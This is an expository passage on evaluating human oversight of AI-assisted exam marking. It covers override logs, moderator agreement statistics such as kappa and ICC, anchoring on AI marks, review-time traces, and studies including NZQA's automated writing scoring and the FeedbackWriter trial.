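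But the lecturer could see the AI's mark during the second look, so anchoring may have influenced some of the changes. All eight raised the human mark towards a higher AI mark. In one note, the lecturer called the link in a student's answer "implicit but defensible", which a marker who had not seen the AI's 0.5 might have judged differently. An expert could test for anchoring by re-marking those answers without seeing either mark. The lecturer was the study's only marker, reviewer and coder, and explains that no colleague taught the same material.

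The log also leaves out most of the disagreements. In those 20 exams, the two sets of marks differed by at least half a mark on 116 of the 440 marked parts. Only 18 of those differences appear in the log, and the other 98 remained without a recorded reason. In the log's nineteenth case, both marks were 0, and the lecturer reconsidered it along with the student's other drawings.

Some of the missing cases would have been informative. Two students made the same error in a drawing, joining two points that should have stayed separate. The AI system gave both full marks, and the lecturer gave both lower marks. One case is in the log, but the other appears only in the article's discussion, which attributes the AI's mistake to a note the student had written on the page. An earlier version of the log had also omitted five of the changes to marks for drawings. Software that required the lecturer to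 enter a reason with each change would have prevented that omission.

### What the Greek teachers wrote

Some reasons for changing a mark can't be found in the script. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers to mark an exercise that already carried a wrong mark, and at the end of the experiment invited them to add or explain anything in an open question. Some teachers expressed reservations about AI grading. About three in four of those comments concerned students' individual circumstances, and about one in four concerned technical limits, such as AI being less suited to the humanities.

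One teacher asked whether an AI system could know that a student had been ill or that the class had missed lessons because teachers were absent. Another wrote, "Learning difficulties influence grading." A third asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if the school held the child back a year.

These comments show what some teachers think a mark should take into account, but not why they chose the marks they gave in the experiment, because nobody asked them to explain a particular mark. The three-in-four figure covers only teachers who chose to write and voiced reservations, and the article doesn't report how many there were.

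Whether a student's circumstances are a relevant reason depends on what the mark is for. A teacher writing a school report may be free to consider a long illness. A reviewer marking an anonymous exam shouldn't know about it, and the exam board may handle illness through a separate process. If the course allows such reasons, a coder needs a record outside the script to check them. Free text could expose details of a student's health or family to everyone who can open the marking log, so the reviewer could instead select the code and refer to a confidential record.

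### Reasons written after the decision

A reviewer usually writes her reason for an override after she has chosen the mark. She may have lowered the mark because the handwriting annoyed her, then looked in the rubric for a justification. If she finds a real weakness in the answer, her reason will be true even though it did not cause the override, and checking it against the script can't reveal that.

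Checking a marker's other decisions may help show whether her stated reason explains her overrides. Suppose she gives "no units" as the reason for 12 overrides. A coder can look for scripts with missing units among the marks she approved. If the AI system gave full marks on 30 such scripts and she changed none of them, missing units don't explain when she overrides. She may have overlooked the missing units on those scripts, or something else may have prompted the 12 overrides. If she instead lowered the mark on nearly every script with missing units, the stated reason is much more believable. This check applies the tracking condition to a single reason by testing whether her decisions respond to the feature she cites.

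AlGhamdi deducted marks from both drawings with the same error, so they pass this test on a small scale. The test works best for features that a coder can find quickly, such as missing units. A reason such as "the argument lacks depth" is much harder to check for in approved scripts.

### Explaining only disagreement

With most logs, a reviewer has to give a reason only when she changes the AI's recommendation. Approving the AI's 7 takes one click, while entering a 5 takes a click, a new mark and a sentence of explanation. If the sentence takes 45 seconds to write, it uses more than half of the 72 seconds she has for the next script. When she is unsure whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7, she has an incentive to leave the 7.

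Requiring reviewers to give a reason for each override can change how often they override. If a course starts requiring reasons in March and overrides fall in April, the AI system may have improved, or reviewers may have stopped making changes they would have to justify. Randomly assigning scripts to reviewers who must give reasons and reviewers who needn't, then comparing their override rates, would help to separate these explanations.

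Slight and colleagues and Alsaidan and colleagues studied hospital systems that also required a reason only after an override, and doctors still overrode most of the alerts. But a doctor could do this with a click, and neither study compared the same alerts with and without the requirement, so it is unclear how much having to write a reason would discourage teachers from changing marks. Hospitals also have a better argument for making overrides harder, because ignoring a serious alert may injure a patient, whereas a marking course has no similar reason to presume that the AI's mark is right.

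A system that records reasons only for overrides collects none for approvals. In Borchers and colleagues' study of AI-drafted feedback, 57 of the 117 teachers never changed a draft. If the software had asked for a reason with every edit, it would have collected none from these 57, including any who approved drafts without reading them.

### Sampling reasons for approvals

A course could also require reasons for approvals. In the log with 950 approvals and 50 overrides, recording a reason for every approval, at 45 seconds each, would take nearly 12 of the reviewer's 20 paid hours. Recording reasons for 50 randomly chosen approvals would take under 40 minutes.

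The request should appear just after the reviewer approves the mark. If she knows beforehand which scripts the software has chosen, she can read those carefully and skim the rest. If she can reopen the script before answering, she may read it for the first time then. Closing the script prevents this, but even a careful reviewer may then struggle to remember the student's exact wording.

She could also paraphrase the justification the AI system displays beside its mark. It would be better to ask her for something from the script that the justification doesn't mention, such as the weakest step in the student's argument. "Agrees with the rubric" would count as no usable reason, as it would for an override.

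If all 50 reasons are usable, the formula for a rate of zero gives an upper 95% limit of about 6% on the share of her approvals for which she would have had no usable reason. She may still have approved wrong marks, because a reviewer can read a script, misjudge it and explain the decision clearly.

Sampling does little to reduce the extra time it takes to disagree. With 50 requests spread over 950 approvals, she spends an average of about 2.4 seconds explaining each approval, compared with 45 seconds for each override. A course could equalise the average times by asking about a random 5% of both approvals and overrides, but it would then collect only two or three reasons from the 50 overrides. A one-click question about every mark, such as which rubric item was hardest to judge, would also equalise them and take about 80 minutes in total at five seconds each. The hospital records suggest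 that many of those clicks would soon become automatic.

Reading the reasons takes longer than collecting them. If a coder spends two minutes on each of 100 reasons and a second coder checks a quarter of them, the work takes just over four hours. In that time, an expert could re-mark about 50 approved scripts without seeing the AI's marks. Re-marking is the better use of that time if staff want to know how many errors the reviewer misses. Coding the reasons is more useful if staff already know that marks are going wrong and need to decide whether to fix the AI system, the rubric or the reviewer's training.

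## Agreement between moderators

Exam boards and universities often check marking by having two people mark the same scripts and counting how often they agree. The method needs no reference marks, so it costs less than hiring independent experts. Agreement is harder to interpret when both moderators have seen a mark proposed by an AI system, since that mark may be the only reason they agree.

### Three kinds of agreement

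A course that reports "90% agreement" could be comparing:

- two people who mark the same scripts
- a person and an AI system that mark the same scripts separately
- an AI system and a person who has already seen its marks

The last of these is 100% minus the override rate, so Reviewers A and B, who each changed 6% of the recommendations, would both score 94%.

Two people, or a person and an AI system, judge a script independently only if each marks blind, without seeing the other's mark. High blind agreement between people shows that a student's mark depends little on which moderator marks the script. It doesn't prove that the marks are right, since two moderators who trained on the same sample scripts may have learned to overlook the same weakness.

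### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two moderators judge 100 scripts blind, as pass or fail:

| | Second moderator passes | Second moderator fails |
|---|---|---|
| First moderator passes | 85 | 5 |
| First moderator fails | 5 | 5 |

Percentage agreement is the share of scripts on which they reach the same result, here (85 + 5)/100, or 0.90.

Much of this agreement would occur even if they ignored the students' work. Each moderator passes 90 scripts. If they gave out those passes at random, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the scripts and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far they got from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

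κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is 0.44 here, even though the moderators agree on 90% of scripts, because when the first moderator fails a script, the second is as likely to pass it as to fail it.

Kappa also depends heavily on how common fails are. In each row below, the moderators agree on 90 of 100 scripts, and each fails five of the other ten that the other passes.

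| Both pass | Both fail | Split | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 82% | 0.44 |
| 89 | 1 | 10 | 89% | 0.11 |

When almost everyone passes, two moderators can agree on most scripts without showing that they can recognise a fail. The low kappa is a good reason to be cautious about such agreement. But the moderators in the last row may have had few weak scripts to judge, so the low kappa doesn't show that they are more careless than those in the first.

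The same thing happens with real marks. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, compared AI and human marks on a national writing test in New Zealand. On one task, the AI matched the human mark on 75.9% of responses for content and 74.0% for accuracy, which covers grammar and spelling. Yet kappa was only 0.354 for content, compared with 0.541 for accuracy. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 63% for content and 43% for accuracy, so the content marks must have been more tightly bunched. A course should therefore publish the counts behind its kappa so that readers can see how many fails there were.

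### When both moderators see the AI's result

Now suppose the two moderators see the AI system's pass or fail before deciding on the 100 scripts. They both pass 92 and both fail 4. They disagree on the other 4, of which each passes 2. Agreement rises from 0.90 to 0.96. Each moderator passes 94 scripts, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06², or about 0.887, and kappa rises from 0.44 to about 0.65.

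The course leader could correctly report that moderation has become more consistent. To find out whether it has become more accurate, she needs reference marks. Suppose independent experts decide that ten of the scripts should fail. The results could then break down like this:

| | Blind | After seeing the AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Both correctly pass | 85 | 89 |
| Both correctly fail | 5 | 4 |
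| Split, should fail | 5 | 3 |
| Split, should pass | 5 | 1 |
| Both wrongly pass | 0 | 3 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 190 | 190 |

The moderators are right 95% of the time whether or not they see the AI system's result, but when they see it, more of their errors fall on scripts where they agree. The AI passed three scripts that should have failed. One of the two moderators would have failed each of these scripts without seeing the AI's result, but both pass all three after seeing it. The result anchors both moderators' judgments in the same direction, much as the proposed 5 may have influenced the Greek teachers.

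This matters because courses usually send only split decisions to a third person. If that person always decides correctly, blind moderation leaves no wrong results, while sighted moderation passes three students who should have failed. However, sighted moderation leaves the third person only four scripts to settle, compared with ten under blind moderation.

The same rise in agreement could also come from a real improvement, perhaps because the AI system helped the moderators notice things they had missed. If the experts had decided that only six scripts should fail, the two sets of results could mean that accuracy rose from 95% to 98%, and the 0.96 and 0.65 would be unchanged.

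### An experiment with blind and sighted moderators

Moderators who see the AI's result might agree more because they anchor on it or because they mark more accurately. To distinguish between these explanations, a course could run an experiment with four moderators. For each script, the software randomly picks two of them to mark it blind and shows the other two the AI's result first. Every script is marked under both conditions, and every moderator works under both, but nobody marks the same script twice. Independent experts who have seen none of these results set the reference marks.

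Staff can then compare agreement and accuracy under the two conditions. If agreement rises but accuracy doesn't, a shared anchor is the likely explanation. They should also report accuracy separately for the scripts that the AI system got wrong, since any harm there could be missed in the overall figure.

The experiment would need more than 100 scripts. With 100 under each condition, a fall in split decisions from 10% to 4% has a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 13 percentage points, so the fall could be due to chance. Roughly 280 scripts would give an 80% chance of detecting such a fall. At five minutes a reading, four moderators would need about 93 hours in total, not counting the experts' time. That is a lot for one course but not for an exam board. A course that already re-marks scripts blind as part of an audit would have some of the data.

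### Agreement on grades and marks

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement alike, so an A against a B counts the same as an A against a fail. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. The most common version in research on AI marking uses squared differences, so a gap of two grades counts four times as much as a gap of one:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

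The choice of statistic can greatly change how closely two sets of marks appear to agree. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) compared AI and blind human marks on 32,406 responses to the New Zealand test, each with a total out of 16. The two totals matched exactly on only 40.1% of responses, and the unweighted kappa was 0.195, but the weighted kappa was 0.872.

The AI and human totals typically differed by 1.2 marks, which gives an average squared difference of 1.44. Based on the spread of each set, pairing the totals at random would give about 11.3. Since 1.44 is about 13% of 11.3, weighted kappa is 0.87. The AI system put the responses in roughly the right order, but the human marker would have given about 60% of them a different total. That could matter a great deal for a response one mark below the pass boundary.

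For marks on a long scale, such as 0 to 100, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the scripts:

ICC = variation between scripts / (variation between scripts + variation between markers + remaining variation)

The absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures whether markers give the same marks. If one marker always gives two marks more than the other, this ICC falls, but an ordinary correlation stays at 1 because the scripts keep the same order and spacing.

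| Decision | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa | The number of scripts that both passed, both failed and split on |
| Ordered grades | Weighted kappa | The share that match exactly and the share one grade apart |
| Marks | ICC | The average difference, with its direction, and the typical size of the difference |

None of these measures shows which exams need a second look. Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025), in *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, used a Bland–Altman plot to find them. It shows the difference between the human and AI marks for each of 70 exams, with limits that should contain about 95% of the differences, and they suggest reassessing exams that fall outside those limits. But this rule will flag roughly 5% of exams however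 closely the marks agree, because the limits widen as the differences grow. A fixed limit, such as the two points that Virginia Tech uses for application essays, flags more essays when agreement gets worse. Olivos and colleagues used older models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), and only one person graded each question, so they couldn't compare human-AI agreement with agreement between human graders.

### One AI system and two human markers

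An AI system's agreement with a human can depend on which human the researchers choose. In *Can AI Grade Like a Human?* (Zacharis and Papadakis, 2025), two people and an AI system independently marked 91 essays from teacher education courses at two Greek universities, using the same rubric.

| Pair | ICC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two human markers | 0.884 | Not given |
| AI and marker Z | 0.406 | 0.367 |
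| AI and marker S | 0.279 | 0.017 |

The two people and the AI system marked the same essays, so their marks can be compared fairly. The two people agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the AI system, which gave marks 2.71 to 3.32 points too high on average. It marked weaker essays too high and stronger ones too low.

If marker S had been the only human in the study, the AI system would have appeared to agree with people no more often than expected by chance, whereas with marker Z alone it would have shown what Zacharis and Papadakis call moderate agreement. They think the gap between the two kappas reflects a lack of standardisation in human grading. That may be part of the reason, but an ICC of 0.884 suggests that the two markers had fairly similar standards. Kappa counts a near miss as a disagreement, so if one marker was slightly more generous than the other, the AI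 system's inflated marks could have matched that marker's categories much more often.

Zacharis and Papadakis also report higher ICCs for the average of two marks, 0.938 for the two people and 0.578 for the AI system with marker Z. These apply only if the course awards the average, so a course that awards a single marker's mark should use the lower ICCs.

### Degree classes at three universities

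OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the report of a project led from the University of Cambridge, compared AI and human marks for 761 psychology essays from three UK universities. Examiners marked the essays between 2022 and 2025. The researchers gave the essays to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in 2026, so no examiner could have anchored on these AI marks. The table shows the combined results for the three AI systems.

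| University | Essays | Same degree class | Weighted kappa | Average difference in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 0.61 | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 0.42 | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 0.33 | 8.3 |

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, published in May 2026, summarises this as a match around half the time, which is the average of the three universities' rates. Counting every essay equally gives about 44%, because most of the essays came from Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers also chose the best instructions for each AI system by testing them on a fifth of the essays and then included those essays in the results, which may have slightly inflated the figures.

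According to OpRaise, the weighted kappa for Cambridge was close to that expected between two human markers, and the other two kappas were lower. The expected value is based on human marking in general. As in the physics olympiad study, the human marks were final marks after moderation. If another examiner marked a sample of the same essays blind, the results would show how much of the disagreement was specific to AI.

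The researchers suspect that agreement was highest at Cambridge because its marks covered the narrowest range. A narrow range makes it easier to get the right degree class by giving everyone a middling mark, but it would normally lower weighted kappa, which was also highest at Cambridge. Something else probably contributed, such as the type of assessment, since all the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams and the Manchester Metropolitan ones were coursework.

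The AI systems agreed with one another much more closely than with the examiners. Their ICC was 0.91, and at least two of the three chose the same degree class for over 99% of essays. They also shared a bias. On average, each gave several marks too few to an essay that examiners had marked at 75 and several too many to one marked at 50. A department that used one AI system to check another would therefore find agreement on many of the marks that examiners would dispute, as it would with moderators who share an anchor.

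### Agreement on partly correct answers

Essays at the top and bottom of the scale caused the most trouble in the OpRaise study, but short answers can show the opposite pattern. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) used 304 answers by Israeli high-school students to two biology questions. An expert judged each answer on ten yes-or-no criteria. A second expert and several AI systems then scored the same answers, and the researchers counted the criteria on which each differed from the first expert.

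The second expert agreed with the first about equally well on weak, middling and strong answers. The AI systems did well on answers that were entirely right or wrong but much worse on partly correct ones. GPT-4o, given only two example answers, differed from the expert on an average of three or more criteria when an answer met four to six of the ten. Models trained on hundreds of marked answers did better.

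A test with many perfect and blank answers could produce a high overall agreement rate even if the AI system misjudged the students who were still learning the topic. Courses should report agreement separately for low, middling and high marks. The human benchmark in this study may be unusually high because the two experts had marked earlier answers together and reviewed the rubric again before the second expert started, although a well-run moderation process would also include both steps.

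### AI drafts and teaching portfolios

In *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues, 2026), six assessors at an Australian university each marked one trainee teacher's portfolio without AI and another with it. The AI tool found relevant excerpts, suggested scores and drafted feedback. Ersozlu and colleagues conclude that the workflow helped make moderation more consistent and fairer.

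This consistency mostly concerned the form of the feedback and did not come from comparing blind judgements. All six assessors used sub-headings with AI, compared with two without it, and they covered an average of 6.8 of the seven teaching standards instead of 5.3. Some similarity was inevitable because they were editing drafts from the same tool. The study reports no measure of how closely the assessors' scores agreed, with or without AI. Its kappa of 0.82 measures agreement between two researchers who sorted the assessors' comments into themes.

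The assessors were asked to form a view before opening the AI output, so the study could have collected blind judgements. Recording those first scores and comparing them with the final ones would have shown whether the AI tool brought the assessors' scores closer together. Comparison with the marking done without AI would still have been complicated, because everyone marked a portfolio on teaching literacy first and one on mathematics second. Ersozlu and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot attribute the differences to AI alone.

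They also compared the AI system's feedback with the assessors'. The two strongly converged on 52% of the judgements, partly converged on 26% and reached different conclusions on 15%. In the remaining 7%, the AI system's feedback included evidence that the assessors had not mentioned. In the discussion afterwards, assessors responded to disagreements by returning to the portfolio and explaining their reasoning. This is a good use of an AI system in moderation, but a target for high agreement would discourage it. The assessors also pointed out that judgements can be consistent without being fair.

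### New Zealand's "80+%"

In May 2025, the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) began using AI to mark a writing test that counts towards the country's main school qualification. According to the Otago Daily Times, a conference paper by the secondary teachers' union, the Post Primary Teachers' Association, quotes NZQA as claiming an agreement range of "80+%" between the AI and human markers and describes this as at least as good as agreement between humans.

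NZQA's own documents contain several agreement figures:

| Agreement | What matched |
|---|---|
| About 80% | "Achievement" in the 2024 pilot, apparently meaning pass or fail |
| 62% | Exact marks on the rubric's four elements, 2024 pilot |
| 64.9% | Exact marks on the four elements, May 2025 |
| 79.6% | Exact marks on the four elements, May 2026, with a newer AI system |
| 40.1% | Exact totals out of 16, May 2026, with the newer system |

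The 80% from the pilot and the 79.6% from 2026 measure different things. If the pilot figure does refer to pass or fail, its kappa would depend on the pass rate: 0.60 if half the students passed and about 0.38 if 80% did. NZQA's public web page *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* gives the 79.6% and says that 84.5% of totals were within one point, but leaves out the 40.1%.

The comparison with human markers is weaker than it sounds. NZQA's chief executive told 1News, in *AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025), that the 80% was the same as if humans did the marking. A later letter from NZQA (2025) gives human rates of 87% for check-marking of end-of-year exams and 75% for moderation of work marked in schools, but both come from other assessments. They also overstate independent agreement if the checkers could see the first mark. Dong and colleagues similarly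 compare the newer system's weighted kappa of 0.717 in 2025 with a typical human figure of about 0.6, which comes from published research and a different writing test.

NZQA has better evidence on agreement between the AI and human markers. For the May 2025 test, it had 43 experienced markers score 20,128 responses without seeing the AI's marks. It mainly chose responses that were near the pass boundary or that the AI had marked with low confidence. This focuses the markers' effort where a wrong mark is most likely to change a result, but the figures don't describe the whole test. Dong and Darr recommend adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts and consider having two people mark each one. Double marking would give NZQA a measure of agreement between humans on the same scripts, which it doesn't yet have.

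School News (2025) also quotes a claim that AI marking combined with checks on 40% of the work gives agreement "far higher than human-to-human". Some of that agreement is automatic, because NZQA uses the human mark when the two differ, so the final mark on every checked script matches the checker's. Even if the AI system agreed with humans on only 80% of the unchecked scripts, the overall rate would be 88%.

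According to the union's paper, the high agreement rate helped to reduce the number of check markers from 100 in 2024 to 34. NZQA gives a count of 43 for May 2025, which may cover a different round of tests. NZQA previously assigned a check marker to every human marker. Now that AI does the first marking, there are fewer people to check, so some of the fall would have happened whatever the agreement rate.

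The union accepts AI as an aid but opposes fully automated marking of high-stakes work. It argues that on complex work, AI agrees with humans much less than humans agree with each other. The Greek coursework study supports this, but it is weak evidence about New Zealand's writing test because it tested a different kind of AI system on longer essays. The union also argues that teachers learn the standards by marking. Agreement rates don't measure the learning teachers would lose if AI did the marking, but that loss would eventually make the rates less useful, because they depend on the skill of the human markers AI is compared with. OpRaise similarly warns that universities may struggle to return to human marking once they have moved staff and money elsewhere.

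Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA could save effort on the roughly 10,000 scripts near the pass boundary by checking fewer of them or by letting markers review the AI's scores instead of marking blind. Reviewing the scores would probably raise the agreement rate even if the marks did not improve. NZQA also retrains the AI on marks from these checks, so the AI would be learning partly from human marks that its own scores had influenced. NZQA would then need a blind random sample to tell whether the AI was still getting closer to what markers would decide on their own.

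## Review time, edits and other traces of the work

Re-marking scripts and coding reasons take hours of an expert's time. A marking platform can collect other evidence automatically by recording what a reviewer does before giving the final mark. Each of these traces could reveal a failure of control but also has an innocent explanation.

| What the log shows | Failure it could reveal | Innocent explanation it can't exclude |
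|---|---|---|
| She never opened the student's work | She approved the mark unread | She read a printed copy |
| She had the work open for a few seconds | She read little or none of it | She had read it in an earlier session |
| She entered the mark before opening the work | She took the mark from the AI system | She marked on paper and entered the marks later |
| She changed none of the AI's judgements | She accepts whatever it proposes | The judgements were right |
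| She inserted a suggested comment at once | She passed it on unread | It said what she had already decided to say |
| She edited none of the comments she inserted | She didn't compare them with the work | They needed no changes |

The log also has to record who took each action. In the Washington state pilot that Tian and colleagues studied, both teachers and students could start the AI grading, so a record that the AI graded a piece of work doesn't show that a teacher was involved.

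### Four seconds and four minutes

If a reviewer approves the mark for an 800-word essay four seconds after opening it, she did not read the essay in that sitting, because 800 words take more than three minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If she also had no earlier session and no other copy, she never read it. An approval after four minutes is much harder to interpret, because she may have spent the time on the phone. The software could stop the clock when nobody touches the mouse, but it would then miss the time she spends reading a page without scrolling.

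Time spent on the task may also be a poor guide to whether the decision was right. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people recruited online checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. They averaged 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, and 55 seconds whether they judged a figure rightly or wrongly. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

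The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of slips such as confused digits, but only 31% of the errors they had to understand the reporting rules to spot. Likewise, a reviewer who doesn't know the chemistry can study a script for ten minutes and miss the mistake.

Rejecting wrong advice may take longer in some tasks. *Automated decision aids* reports that people looking for conflicts between aircraft were slower when they correctly rejected wrong advice than in matched cases without advice. But Beck and colleagues' average times show no such difference between right and wrong suggestions, so a slow decision in a course isn't necessarily a careful one.

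### When review times fall

If review times fall during a term, reviewers may have become careless, or the AI system may have improved. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a model of checking that shows why the clock can't distinguish these explanations. If a script's mark contains an error and the reviewer looks for it steadily, her chance of finding it within *t* minutes is

1 − e^(−*t*/κ),

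where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. If κ is two minutes, she has a 45% chance of finding it in 72 seconds and an 86% chance in four minutes.

In this model, the reviewer weighs her time against the harm from a missed error, so she checks for less time when she expects fewer errors. Each tenfold fall in the error rate she expects cuts her checking time by about 2.3κ, or 4.6 minutes here, as long as she still checks at all. If the AI system's actual error rate has also fallen tenfold, she lets through the same number of errors as before because there are fewer to miss, but if it hasn't changed, she lets through ten times as many.

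Lijo therefore argues for measuring time saved together with the errors that get through. The model's predictions still need testing on people, because Lijo's experiment used an AI reviewer to check AI-drafted financial briefs. When given an error rate for the drafter that was only a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

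Total time can support a firmer conclusion than the time on any one script. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the condition for a substantive review of everything:

number of items × time needed for each ≤ reviewer time available

In the 1,000-script course, 20 hours of logged work is too little for a five-minute reading of every script, whatever the explanation for a particular approval. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites evidence from patent offices. After promotions that reduced the time they had for each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average.

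### Which pages the reviewer opened

A more detailed log can record which parts of the work the reviewer opened, although she may open a page without taking it in. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system. Software diagnosed each fault, and the students could check the diagnosis by clicking on readings, which stayed visible for ten seconds.

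At the end, the software gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly recall what they had seen. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes the same problem among users of prescribing software. Those who look up more drug references tend to follow wrong advice less often, but some still follow it after opening enough information to see that it is wrong.

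Even so, the readings that students opened showed a difference that checking time did not. In the two groups that worked with the software longest, students who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start opened 97.4% of the readings needed to check later, correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not met one. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that in the same experiment the time spent checking did not differ significantly between these groups.

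Reviewers may even spend less time in total when they check more closely. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-assisted hiring, participants made aware of system errors spent an average of 231 seconds on three levels of pages, compared with 310 seconds in the control group. But they spent longer on the detail pages at one level, 74 seconds compared with 48, and clicked there more often. The groups had only about 30 people each and times varied widely, so chance may explain some of these differences. A marking platform should still record time spent on the student's work separately from time spent on the AI system's summary of it.

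### The FeedbackWriter trial

Lu and colleagues' test of FeedbackWriter in an economics course produced an unusually detailed log of real reviewing. The 354 Michigan students were in 11 sections, each with one teaching assistant. For the first assignment, the researchers randomly assigned some assistants and their sections to FeedbackWriter and the rest to a matching tool without AI suggestions. They swapped the groups for the second assignment. Both groups had the same rubrics and comments from earlier semesters.

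GPT-4o produced the highlights, rubric judgements and suggested comments. Students received feedback on a first draft and then submitted a revised one. The logs cover 703 essays, counting both drafts:

| Logged action | Count |
|---|---|
| Left an AI judgement unchanged | 21,523 |
| Reversed an AI judgement | 2,747 |
| Inserted an AI comment | 3,141 |
| Inserted a comment from an earlier semester | 1,348 |
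| Edited a comment after inserting it | 806 |
| Asked for a new AI comment | 230 |
| Moved a highlight | 11 |

The assistants edited about 18% of the comments they inserted. They moved a highlight only 11 times. In interviews, they explained that they used the highlights to find the relevant passage and saw little point in correcting them afterwards, so the low number need not mean that they blindly accepted the AI's choice of sentences. They did correct judgements, because they used those to assign scores. They rarely asked for a new comment because the first was usually good enough or easy to fix by hand.

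Assistants said they accepted AI comments that were specific and well worded and that guided students without giving away the answer. They valued the earlier comments because the instructors had approved them. They edited comments to add a hint, point to a passage, explain why a nearly correct answer fell short, or cut unnecessary words. They dismissed separate AI comments when a student had misunderstood a whole concept and needed one broader explanation.

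Students' revisions improved more when their assistants used FeedbackWriter. Average scores rose from 47% to 69% between drafts, compared with 50% to 67% without AI suggestions. After adjusting for first-draft quality and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimate a gain of five percentage points, or about two more rubric items. The standardised effect is 0.5, roughly equivalent to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. The two conditions did not differ significantly on a later test of the same material.

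GPT-4o also scored the drafts, using the same method that produced the judgements for the assistants. If that method wrongly required a certain phrase, its judgements could lead an assistant to ask for the phrase, and adding it could then raise the student's score. The expert check of 60 essays doesn't rule this out, because Lu and colleagues do not report the scorer's accuracy separately for students with and without AI-assisted feedback. Some of the five-point gain may therefore come from errors shared by the judgements and the scores.

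Assistants took about as long with FeedbackWriter as without it, but these times run from the first logged action on each essay to the last, so they include any breaks. Assistants using FeedbackWriter produced an average of 286 words of feedback, compared with 157 without it. Lu and colleagues also identify checking and editing the tool's suggestions as a main use of their time. Similar total times therefore don't show that assistants spent as long reading the essays.

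The trial did not test whether assistants caught wrong suggestions. The researchers planted no known errors and did not report how the assistants' final judgements compared with the expert's. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes the assistants as agreeing with about 88% of the AI's judgements and presents their corrections as evidence that human oversight matters, but the 88% would include any errors they missed.

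Lu and colleagues may already have the data to estimate a detection rate. The AI scorer differed from the expert on roughly 320 of 2,100 judgements. If about half of the 60 essays came from the FeedbackWriter condition, and the assistants saw the same AI judgements, they reviewed about 160 of these errors. Comparing their final judgements with the expert's would show how many they corrected.

### Empty and filled boxes

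*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines default rules as pre-set courses of action that apply when people do not specify a preference. Defaults can have large effects. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023) gives the example of organ donation, where countries that require people to opt in have substantially fewer donors than those that presume consent.

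In a marking platform, the default setting changes what the log records even if the reviewer pays the same attention. Suppose an AI system suggests 100 comments. The reviewer ignores 60, reads the other 40, and wants to use 30 of those.

| | Box starts empty | Box starts with the suggestion in it |
|---|---|---|
| Logged actions | 30 insertions | 10 deletions |
| Comments sent to students | 30 | 90 |
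| Suggestions sent unread | 0 | 60 |
| Apparent acceptance rate | 30% | 90% |

A reviewer has to act to accept a suggestion if the box starts empty, but to reject it if the box is already filled with the suggestion. A department that compares acceptance rates from two platforms without checking their defaults could easily mistake an effect of the software for a difference in how carefully people reviewed the suggestions.

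FeedbackWriter used both kinds of default on the same screen, where it filled in the judgements and left the comment boxes empty. Assistants kept 88.7% of the judgements but inserted an AI comment for only about 13% of rubric items. The difference in defaults can't explain all of this gap, because many items needed no comment.

A default or an extra step can also change what people decide. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that an extra click at a critical point can slow people down and reduce their reliance on AI. Beck and colleagues made rejection more work for half of their participants by asking them to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants missed more errors and rejected fewer correct figures. With an empty comment box, rejecting a suggestion is no harder than accepting it, but a reviewer can still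 insert the suggestion with one click and send it unread.

### Changes of wording and changes of judgement

The size of an edit does not reliably show whether it changed a judgement. Changing "Your definition is correct" to "Your definition is incorrect" adds only two letters but reverses the message to the student. Cutting a long comment in half may leave its judgement unchanged. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores measures of AI influence based on similarity between texts. Such a measure could help show how much wording a reviewer kept, but one that only counted changed characters would score the reversed judgement as a trivial edit.

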